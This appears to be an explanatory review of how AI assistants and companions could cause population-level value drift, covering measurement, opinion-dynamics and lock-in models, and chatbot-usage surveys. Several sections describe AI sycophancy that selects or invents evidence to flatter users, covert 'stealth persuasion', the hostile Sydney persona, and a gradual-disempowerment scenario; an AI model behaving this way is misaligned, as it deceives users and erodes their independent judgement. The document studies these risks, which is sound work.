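# How AI companions, tutors and assistants could shift the values and beliefs of a population

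## What value drift is and how a shift in a population is measured

Value drift is a lasting, directional change in the beliefs, attitudes or values of a population, and nobody needs to have intended it. Psychologists have traced changes of this kind to migration, education and economic crises. Conversational AI has become a further candidate because of its reach: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for a change in a model's own values during training, as in *Value Drifts* (2025), which is a separate subject.)

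Suppose a sixteen-year-old uses the same assistant every afternoon to study subjects like the causes of a war, asks a social network's chatbot to sum up the news, and talks to a character in a companion app in the evening when she is upset about a quarrel. Even if none of these systems argues for anything, every reply emphasizes some considerations and leaves others out, and the same systems write replies for millions of other people. A small slant common to those replies might add up to a shift across a country, or its effect might fade within a day. Finding out which happens requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

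### Systems that can feel like someone

AI companions, tutors and assistants are all presence-capable systems, meaning they converse in real time, keep a persona or voice, may remember the user, and so can feel like someone rather than something. Research on that feeling is older than chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) defines social presence as the "sense of being with another". Early theorists treated it as a quality of the medium, so a text message would always carry less of it than a meeting. Later theorists replied that people adapt to the limits of a medium and can grow just as close by text, given more time.

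The review's 233 findings, drawn from 152 studies, help explain why a plain chat window can be enough to create a sense of presence. All five comparisons of an ordinary desktop screen with a virtual-reality headset found no difference in presence. Of the 15 findings on interactivity, 13 linked greater interactivity to greater presence. Adding a voice or a picture to text usually increased presence too. Oh and colleagues also report that presence is associated with persuasion, though their examples come from an online shop and a physical robot, not from politics or morals.

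A television presenter can seem like company too. Scholars have called this parasocial interaction since 1956, and Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that it stays one-sided because the viewer's reaction does not reach the performer. A social media feed responds to its user, but only by selecting and ranking what other people have made. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots write a new answer for one person, in private, and can draw on the earlier conversation.

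Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, attribute the sense of a relationship to the three features in their title. Replies that fit what the user has just said supply the present, memory supplies the past, and a steady persona supplies the other. Users can easily return to the companion because it is available at any hour. In 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers, they found users who felt guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion they knew to be artificial. People who post about such feelings are not typical users, so the posts can't show how common the feelings are. Presence also takes time to form. *Designing for Being-With* (2026) treats it as an effect of patterned interaction, not a fixed attribute of a medium, so a pupil who asks one question about fractions may feel none.

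### Beliefs, attitudes and values

A belief is what a person takes to be true. An attitude is whether they favour a particular thing. A value is a general goal, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across situations. Someone may believe that a higher minimum wage would lift families out of poverty, favour raising it, and do both because they value the welfare of strangers.

A history lesson can correct a belief in one sentence without changing any attitude. Changing a value has wider effects, because many attitudes depend on it. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), in *Attitudes and Values*, describe an experiment in which an attack on the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did. Their explanation is that people rarely question their values and so have few arguments ready to defend them.

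The most widely used account of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his own summary, Schwartz (2022) lists ten basic values and arranges them in a circle according to which goals fit together and which compete. They fall into four higher-order groups:

- openness to change (self-direction, stimulation), which opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition)
- self-enhancement (power, achievement), which opposes self-transcendence (universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, and benevolence, meaning concern for those close by)

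Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. Most people care about most of the ten values to some degree but rank them differently, so their choices depend on how they trade one value off against another. Taking a better-paid job in another city, for example, serves achievement but may conflict with benevolence. Experiments support the circular arrangement of the values. When researchers raise the importance of one value, its neighbours tend to rise with it and its opposites tend to fall.

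Some of that trade-off between values can come from the scoring. The European Social Survey uses a short version of a common questionnaire that describes fictitious people by what they consider important and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Researchers then often subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores, to separate priorities from a habit of ticking high numbers. After this adjustment, one score can rise only if another falls.

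Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found an average correlation of 0.55 between a person's earlier and later scores on the same value. Values were more stable among people who ranked them highly, with a correlation of 0.77. But this correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it would not change if everyone in a country moved the same distance in the same direction. Changes in the average have to be measured separately. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used German panels that ran for 18 and 26 years and found that values kept changing slowly until about the age of 40, with self-transcendence and conservation becoming more important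 and self-enhancement less important.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 150 Americans talk through somebody else's dilemma with a chatbot, while 50 others read fixed AI-written text. The chatbot groups then gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones, but the difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which was done without AI. A shift in what is on someone's mind is therefore weak evidence that their values have changed, and a questionnaire filled in straight after a conversation cannot distinguish the two.

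### What counts as drift

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state one would not normally reach unaided. For a population, the baseline has to be what people would have come to think without the AI. An earlier survey is a poor substitute, because values also change for other reasons. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, collects examples. Turkish youth became more individualistic and competitive between 1989 and 1995. Young Europeans put more weight on security and tradition after the 2008 financial crisis, and Finnish students had done much the same after the attacks of September 2001, but only briefly. In Central and Eastern Europe, however, researchers found that the collapse of the communist regimes had no significant effect on values five or six years later. Comparing surveys from before and after the arrival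 of chatbots would mix the effects of chatbots with other influences of this sort, so studies with a comparison group deserve more trust.

Stable survey results can also mislead. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the possibility that widely used AI could slow the ordinary change of values by anchoring users to older ones. Surveys would then show no change in years when values would have shifted without the AI.

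A government or company may deliberately set an AI system to favour one side. It may use overt persuasion, a conversation openly devoted to changing someone's mind, or stealth persuasion, which slips undisclosed arguments into talk about other things. Drift can arise without such a plan, from a slant in the training data or from sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter users more than is warranted. Bengio and colleagues classify the two problems separately, placing influence and manipulation under malicious use and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. The remedies differ, but a survey would show the same shift in opinion in either case.

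Much change in values and beliefs is simply learning. A pupil who gives up a false belief about vaccines after a clear explanation would probably be glad of the change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones, but the two can be difficult to tell apart. One reasonable test is whether the person had a real chance to notice and question the influence, and would keep the new view after learning where it came from. Unnoticed change tends to fail this test. Few surveys include questions like these, so even a large measured shift does not show whether the change was bad.

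### Averages, spreads and tails

Researchers usually measure the size of a shift in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's answers are. If support for a policy on a 0–100 scale has an SD of 25 points, then a shift of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. Using SDs lets researchers compare shifts across different questionnaires. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, shifts of 0.31 to 0.43 scale points equalled 0.37 to 0.51 SD, because the SD of participants' answers at the start was only about 0.84 points.

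The views of a population can change in their average, in their spread, or only at the extremes. The table shows some simple cases for views that follow a bell curve.

| Change | Average | SD | Beyond 2 SD, upper end | Beyond 2 SD, lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Everyone moves up by 0.1 SD | +0.10 | 1.00 | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Spread narrows by a tenth | 0 | 0.90 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
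| Spread widens by a tenth | 0 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| One person in 200 moves from the centre to +2.5 SD | +0.01 | 1.02 | 2.8% | 2.3% |

A shift of 0.1 SD would be hard to notice in any one person, but across a population it moves about 4 people in 100 over the midpoint, from one side of a yes-or-no question to the other. In a country of ten million adults, that is 400,000 people. The share of people more than 2 SD above the original average rises from about 2.3% to 2.9%. This can be correctly reported as a rise of 0.6 percentage points or as an increase of about a quarter in the size of the group, which sounds much larger.

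Narrowing is one form of homogenisation, which is a fall in the variety of views or expression across people. It can happen with or without a change in the average. The average can also shift without homogenisation. In the dilemma experiment, participants moved in a common direction without any detectable convergence, although a sample large enough to estimate an average precisely can still be too small to detect a change in spread.

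The last row is especially relevant to companion apps. If one person in 200 changes drastically and nobody else changes, the upper extreme grows nearly as much as it would if the whole population shifted by 0.1 SD, but the average moves only about an eighth as far. A survey of two thousand people would very likely miss this change.

### From one conversation to a country

A single formula connects what happens to an individual with what happens to a population:

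**average shift = share exposed × effect on the exposed × share of the effect that lasts**

Exposure covers how many people encounter a message, how often, for how long and with how few competing sources. The formula combines these into one number, which is crude but good enough for rough calculations.

In an invented country of ten million adults, support for nuclear power averages 50 on a 0–100 scale, with an SD of 25. Over a year, 40% of adults discuss energy with an assistant that leans slightly in favour. Those conversations raise their support by 0.2 SD, or 5 points, and a quarter of that gain remains a year later. The lasting shift in the population is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02 SD, or half a point, which moves about 80,000 people from below the midpoint to above it. If every adult had been exposed and the whole effect had lasted, the shift would have been ten times as large, even though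 each conversation was no more persuasive.

An experiment that has every participant hold one conversation and measures opinion straight afterwards estimates only the middle term. This is one reason such experiments can find sizeable effects while weeks of ordinary use have so far changed political opinion very little.

Trials of ordinary use usually report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a system, including people who never encountered its message. Suppose researchers gave the invented assistant to 1,000 people, and 400 of them brought up energy. An effect of 0.2 SD on those 400 averages out to 0.08 SD across all 1,000. The 0.08 figure is more useful for predicting the effect of a general release, provided the participants use the assistant much as other people would. It already includes the share of people exposed, so multiplying it by 40%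 again would count that share twice.

The formula also gives only the average shift, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose everyone used a sycophantic assistant that moved each user 0.2 SD further in the direction they already leaned. The average would not change, but the share of people more than 2 SD from it would rise from 2.3% to 3.6% at each end. A uniform shift of 0.1 SD would change the extremes less.

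The product of the three terms also leaves out people who never use a chatbot. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues give the example of a family member whose AI-amplified certainty about political claims lowers the standard of proof for the whole household. Such indirect influence would make the true total larger than the product, while relatives who argue back would reduce it.

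## Models of how individual changes add up

People return to the same assistant for years, and each conversation affects views that earlier conversations, friends and the news have already changed. Multiplying exposure, effect and persistence leaves this out, because it treats the share of an effect that lasts as a known number. Formal models calculate what repeated conversations would do under stated assumptions. They cannot show that views are already drifting, but they help identify which assumptions determine whether the predicted shift is large or close to zero.

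### Routes from a conversation to a population

Chatbots can change a user's beliefs through argument, which is the most familiar route, or simply by choosing which facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical woman with doubts about the flu shot on a day with two relevant headlines. One reports a new study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction. If a chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction, it has told her nothing false, but she may well become more worried.

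A user may also let an AI system form a belief for them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) calls this belief offloading and sets three conditions for it. The person adopts the belief because of how the system framed, combined or recommended it (uptake). They then reason from it or act on it (formation). Finally, the belief continues to guide them later and in other situations (integration). In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, is told Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation, and keeps shopping there. Over time, other people come to see the newcomer as posh, and the newcomer does too, although their own convictions might have led them to the cheaper Aldi.

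Under these conditions, looking up a fact is not belief offloading. Asking for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then deciding is not offloading either; Guingrich and colleagues call it delegation. If the chatbot had compared the shops' prices and left the choice open, the newcomer would have delegated only the search. It is hard to observe whether someone has offloaded a belief, because uptake depends on what the person would have believed without the system, and people can feel that they reasoned independently when they did not. Guingrich and colleagues treat offloading as a matter of degree and offer no data on how common it is.

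Flattery reinforces views the user already holds. The chatbot agrees, the user becomes surer and states the view more firmly, and the chatbot agrees again. Experiments have tested parts of this loop on moral judgements, but its long-run effects have so far been studied mostly with models.

Chatbot users also influence people who never use one. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a minority who rely on AI to form their beliefs could shift a much wider network, even through weak ties. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) likewise argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that habits formed with language models spread through ordinary exchanges between people. The best evidence for such a cascade is about voting, which is a simpler act than changing one's mind. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues cite, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, a trial with 61 million Facebook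 users in which messages about voting affected recipients and their close friends.

### A simple averaging model

Models of opinion dynamics usually represent an opinion as a number and give a rule for updating it. In the DeGroot model, one of the classical rules that *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reviews, people average the opinions of their neighbours until everyone agrees. A simpler version has only one influence, an assistant whose answers lean towards a position *s*. Each month a person moves a fraction *a* of the way from their present view to *s*, so after *n* months the gap between their view and *s* is (1 − *a*)ⁿ times its original size.

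With *a* = 0.01, a person closes about 11% of the gap in a year and 45% in five years, and eventually reaches *s*. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data. They show how monthly shifts too small to notice can add up to a large one if nothing opposes them.

Something usually does oppose it. Suppose that each month the person also moves a fraction *b* of the way back towards the view that their upbringing and circle gave them:

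**new view = old view + *a* × (source − old view) + *b* × (upbringing and circle − old view)**

The two pulls balance when the person has closed a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the gap. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.09, this share is 10%, and further use would not raise it. The endpoint depends only on the ratio of the two pulls, so doubling both would bring the person to the same point sooner.

This version is related to the published Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes that model as giving each person a private opinion that never changes, an expressed opinion that responds to other people, and an individual level of susceptibility. The ratio *a*/(*a* + *b*) corresponds to that susceptibility.

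However, the views of a person's circle may also change. Suppose that half of *b* pulls towards a fixed upbringing and half towards the average view of the people around them. Suppose also that half the population uses the assistant and that users and non-users mix freely. Users then close about 14% of the gap, and non-users close about 5% through the influence of the people around them. The population as a whole closes 9.5%, nearly double the 5% it would close if the views of everyone's circle stayed fixed.

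All of this assumes that people give the same weight to opinions far from their own as to opinions close to their own. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* also reviews models in which people respond only to opinions within a certain distance of their own, or move away from opinions they dislike. In those models, an assistant whose views were too far from its users' would have no effect on them or would push them in the opposite direction.

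### A common source and a mirror

An assistant that leans towards the same position with everyone changes the spread of opinion as well as the average. Suppose a population starts with an average of 50 on a 0–100 scale and an SD of 25, and the assistant leans towards 60. If nothing pulls people back towards their starting views, five years of use raise the average to 54.5 and cut the SD to about 14, because people far from 60 move further than people close to it. If people are pulled back, the average settles at 51 and the SD at 22.5, so the average moves by only 0.04 SD while the spread narrows by a tenth. A survey that reported only averages would miss most of this change, especially if the assistant leaned towards a position near the middle. Some writers expect chatbots to pull users towards expert opinion, which on certain questions is far from the middle.

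If a source mirrors each user by repeating their view, the view does not move. If it answers with a version 50% farther from the population average, each user's distance from the average grows by 0.5% a month, or 35% over five years. The pull back with *b* = 0.09 would limit this growth to about 6% in total. The population average does not change in either case.

Chandra and colleagues get a sharper split by modelling confidence. Their simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, more often the one she currently finds likelier. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. She updates her belief by the rules of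 probability, unaware that the chatbot may be flattering her.

When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. The rest became convinced of the true one, so the average belief stayed near the middle even though almost no individual user's belief did. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was more common than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made false certainty rarer but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning users about sycophancy was also only a partial remedy.

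The simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. Real users also talk to people who can correct them, such as a doctor or a sister, so the model's rates don't predict how often people come to hold false beliefs. They do show that careful reasoning doesn't fully protect a user when a sycophantic chatbot selects all the evidence. Actual assistants combine the two patterns, since users share a small number of underlying models while memory and sycophancy adapt the replies to each person. Opinion could therefore converge on subjects where users have no existing view and split on subjects where they already have a strong one.

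### Models that learn from their users

In the averaging model, the common source does not change. Real language models do, because they learn from text and ratings produced by people, many of whom have already used language models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop could lead to lock-in, where one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives fade or vanish.

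Their formal model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person takes a new, noisy measurement. The AI combines the people's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. The people's one mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs. They therefore count those beliefs twice and become overconfident. The AI's next answer includes this inflated confidence, and the people count it again.

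The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂). If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more certain of a false value. With 100 people, this happens when trust in each direction is just over 0.1. New measurements add evidence at a steady rate, but the evidence that people and the AI repeat to each other compounds, so chance errors in the earliest measurements end up outweighing all later ones.

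That threshold may be harder to cross than the number of people in it suggests, because trust tends to shrink as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. If the AI averaged its users, giving each a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI's belief more than their own. The model also omits forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion.

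Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each running on the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held views on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", which was the same language model summarizing the agents' views. On all four questions, the group ended up close to one extreme. In one run, the agents started in two camps, but their views were tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

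These agents received no new evidence from outside, and their instructions specified how far to trust the authority. They also all ran on GPT-4.1-Nano. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites research in which agents that were assigned a perspective drifted towards their model's biases, so some of the convergence may come from that model's biases rather than from the loop.

The evidence from people comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations by 167,000 users of a site that mirrored ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages, focusing on those about morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. But the trend bent downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed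 to a loss of variety after such switches, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Their measure is also indirect, since it tracks what people bring to a chatbot. Someone who asks about fewer moral questions has not necessarily changed their mind about any of them.

The loop is also slow. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, leading language models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals, while the models behind social media feeds can change much faster. That gives people and developers time to notice a problem between updates. Narrowing might occur even without a loop, according to the same essay, because training for good average performance sacrifices performance on rare cases to improve it on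 common ones. Minority views may therefore get poorer treatment from the start.

### Culture and its human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover. It treats cultural ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has depended on human hosts. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, tended to spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could also spread, but the worst tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed.

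If AI systems increasingly create, select and pass on culture, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it helps anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to welcome much of the change. Companions offer patience and affection that many people cannot easily get from others, and opting out becomes harder once friends and colleagues have joined in. Faster cultural change would also leave societies less time to develop what the paper calls "cultural antibodies", the wariness people slowly acquired towards spam and online propaganda.

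Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same persona after a few lines of prompting. However, Sydney is weak evidence for the larger claim because human selection still played a part. People spread the story because it interested them, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep the persona out.

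In terms of the averaging model, Kulveit and colleagues question whether the pull back is towards a fixed point. If parents, teachers and friends have all learned from the same systems, a person's circle drifts along with them and the limit of *a*/(*a* + *b*) no longer holds. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organize, regulate and resist pressure, and they may do so more as AI spreads, which would strengthen the pull back. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that economic and political pressures could wear such resistance down. Neither paper estimates how strong these forces are, so the cultural argument shows only how the limit could fail.

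### Whether small effects accumulate

Most forecasts of large drift rely on small effects adding up. Psychologists who defend that idea often cite Robert Abelson, who argued in 1985 that a batter's skill explains very little of what happens in one turn at bat but matters a great deal over a season. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) applies similar reasoning to politics. A single campaign advertisement barely changes anyone's vote, but it is a tiny part of a lifetime's exposure to political messages. Lifetime exposure could therefore determine most of what people think even if every measured effect is small. This would require effects to last for years, spread through many weak social ties, or work through indirect channels.

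Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, reply that a claim that small effects accumulate needs evidence, or at least reasoning that could be shown to be wrong. They point to the Implicit Association Test, a widely used measure of unconscious bias, whose proponents had said that its small effects build up over time but had not shown this or explained how it happens. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that Abelson's baseball example rests on restrictive assumptions that psychological research is unlikely to meet, and that small departures from them can greatly change the long-term result. The example is also only loosely comparable to persuasion, because a batter brings the same skill to every turn, while a reader who has already heard an argument many times may get nothing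 from hearing it again.

According to Anvari and colleagues, repetition, spread from person to person and scale can make a small effect matter more, while habituation, deliberate resistance and a return to a set point can cancel it. The averaging model can easily include two of these counterforces. The return to a set point is the pull back *b*, and habituation shrinks *a*, here by a tenth every month. The table shows the share of the gap that a person has closed in each case.

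| Assumption | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years | A year after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects accumulate freely | 3.0% | 11% | 45% | 45% |
| Pull back to upbringing and circle | 2.7% | 7% | 10% | 3% |
| Habituation, no pull back | 2.7% | 7% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

After three months the rows are almost identical. If the assistant's position were half an SD from the average user's, a shift of 2.7% of the gap would be less than 0.014 SD, and a simple trial would need more than 80,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. The weekly estimates available so far show no build-up, which is evidence against fast accumulation, but they would not detect a drift this slow. Measuring people again after they stop using the assistant would help distinguish habituation, which leaves a lasting change, from a pull back, which mostly undoes the change.

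Surveys that return to the same people offer indirect evidence on the pull back towards earlier views. If people change their minds for good, answers given two years apart should resemble each other more than answers given four years apart, whereas the interval should make no difference if people merely fluctuate around settled views. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, developed such a test for 183 questions. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied an improved version to 536 sets of answers from American panels between 2006 and 2014. The model of settled views fitted better in 71% of cases and the model of lasting change in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions showed lasting change in every panel, and they concerned behaviour (reading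 a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars) rather than opinions.

This favours a strong pull back, with some reservations. The test looks for individuals who change durably, but if everyone's answers shifted together, as a common source might cause, a version of the settled-views model would still fit. Such shifts were uncommon in those years, since a model with no change in the average fit acceptably in 83% of cases. However, the panels ended before chatbots were widely used, and they followed each person for only about four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that longer panels have produced growing evidence of change after major transitions in adult life.

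Vaisey and Kiley conclude that most of the views they studied had settled before people were old enough to be surveyed. The evidence that views tend strongly to return to where they were after a change therefore comes from adults. It is a much weaker guide to teenagers, whose views may still be forming while they use AI systems.

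## Surveys of who uses chatbots and companions, and for what

In the United Kingdom, 11-to-17-year-olds are more likely than adults to use a chatbot, and their views are less settled. Ofcom, the communications regulator, published the finding on usage in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (November 2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of this age group had used a chatbot in the last six months, compared with 64% of adults. Of the children who used one, 35% did so daily, which is a little over a quarter of the age group.

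*When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), by the Irish online-safety organisation Children of the Digital Age, reports that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, along with parents, in August and September 2026. It applies the 81% figure to internet users aged 8 to 17, so the two accounts differ on whether the youngest children are included.

Figures for American adults are lower. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 of them in February 2026, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% said yes and that 24% used one at least daily. Use fell from 66% among adults under 30 to 23% among those aged 65 and over. In August 2024, only 33% of adults had ever used a chatbot. Because the older question also counted people who had tried one just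 once, use probably grew more than these figures suggest.

Worldwide totals come from the companies that make the chatbots. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and Google's figure of more than a billion monthly Gemini users. A weekly count leaves out people who use a chatbot less than once a week, so ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is larger than it looks.

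### Assistants that people did not go looking for

People can also meet an assistant inside an app they already use for something else. In 2024 Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into the search bars of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The company also offers AI characters that people can message much as they would a friend. When Snapchat launched its chatbot My AI in 2023, it pinned the bot above users' friends in the chat list. On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask about a disputed claim, and everyone who reads the thread sees the reply, whether or not they asked for it.

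In the Pew survey, 14% of US adults (roughly 37 million people) said they used Meta AI, 8% (roughly 21 million) said they used Grok, and 3% (about 8 million) said they used Character.ai, where people talk to characters that other users have built. Pew did not ask about Snapchat's My AI or about Replika, an app built around a single companion. The survey also did not cover children, who are much of Snapchat's audience.

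Figures like these count only people who know they are using the product. Pew also asked about the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Sixty per cent of adults said they read them, and another 10% were not sure. Since only 49% use a chatbot, at least 11% of adults read AI summaries but do not use chatbots. A summary has no persona or memory and is unlikely to feel like a person, but it can favour some facts over others, as a chatbot can.

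AI built into other products may be the main way to reach the half of the country's adults who do not use chatbots. Of these adults, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and about two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many people turn to AI for company or support run from 4% to about a third. One of the broader definitions comes from Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey that Elon University ran from 18 to 22 May. It classed 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". To qualify, a person had to use a language model and have done so in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

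- amusement or entertainment
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- advice on personal matters
- company when lonely
- discussing feelings
- role-playing situations they might face
- romantic chat

About a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, according to a representative survey of 2,028 people by the AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* describes the survey.

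| Source | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever using a chatbot for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Ever using one for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Telecompaper, on Ofcom's survey | UK chatbot users aged 8–17 | Company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of the seven purposes in the past six months | 27% |
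| *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* | UK participants | Emotional support, companionship or social interaction | About 33% |

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from their definitions. Pew's 4% is a share of all adults, half of whom use no chatbot. The share among chatbot users is 8%, close to Ofcom's 9% for children, and the two surveys asked similar questions. Counting use for emotional support or advice raises the American figure considerably, and counting use for amusement raises it further.

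How often people use AI this way matters at least as much. In the British survey, a third of participants had used AI for emotional or social purposes, but fewer than one in ten did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures are the useful ones for estimating exposure, because someone who once asked a chatbot how to word a condolence card has had little opportunity to absorb its values.

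The Bennett School (2025) cites a *Harvard Business Review* study that ranked companionship, therapy and guidance on daily life as the top three uses of generative AI. That study drew on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to describe a chatbot's help with a personal crisis than its help with routine work. Among the purposes Pew Research Center listed, by contrast, searching for information was the most common, at 42% of adults, and companionship was the least common.

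Narrow questions, however, may miss some people who use chatbots for companionship. Mad Cornish Projectionist's *While British Adults Are Less Active on Social Media*, a repost of a *Hollywood Reporter* story, quotes another Ofcom study, in which some adults interviewed seemed to treat AI as a person, "often unconsciously". They asked it about a breakup, for example, or kept it running for company while they worked at home. People who do this without noticing are unlikely to report using AI for companionship. Children of the Digital Age likewise notes that a child who asks a chatbot for advice about a friend may not think of that as company.

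### Most of it happens on general assistants

*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) defines an AI companion as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way. It adds that people can also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude this way, although their makers present them as general tools. The surveys suggest that most emotional use involves such general tools. In the AI Security Institute's survey, general-purpose assistants accounted for nearly six in ten emotional uses, followed by voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa.

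The American figures show the same pattern. Among the Elon survey's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% Gemini, 33% Meta AI and 19% Grok, but only 8% had used Character.AI. These percentages cover use for any purpose, so they do not show where the personal conversations took place. Pew found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support and 3% use Character.AI for any purpose, so at least about seven in ten of those who seek support must get it from other chatbots.

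This matters for value drift because people often use the same system for comfort and for news. A slant in a general assistant can therefore reach people who already confide in it, and may face little competition from other chatbots. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 53% of companion users regularly used only one chatbot, and 46% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they got from AI. However, 35% thought their chatbot agreed with them too much at times, so many users have noticed sycophancy.

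Strong attachment is less common than the label "companion user" implies. Thirty-one per cent of companion users, or about 8% of adult internet users, considered their AI a friend. When the centre asked people to describe the relationship in their own words, the most common theme was that AI is just a tool. Only 11% of companion users, or about 3% of adult internet users, would rather talk to AI than to friends or family. That group is too small to change a national average much, but large enough to matter at the extremes.

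### What people talk about

Surveys rarely cover which subjects people discuss with chatbots, so the best evidence on politics comes from a company's own records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published on 14 October, analysed 250,000 conversations with its assistant Claude over one week. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations on the consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations.

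The share of conversations counted as political also depends on the definition. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used Anthropic's public data for April and May 2026, which classify conversations by their main subject. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The broader October category, which also included following the news, researching policy and navigating government services, was more than ten times as large.

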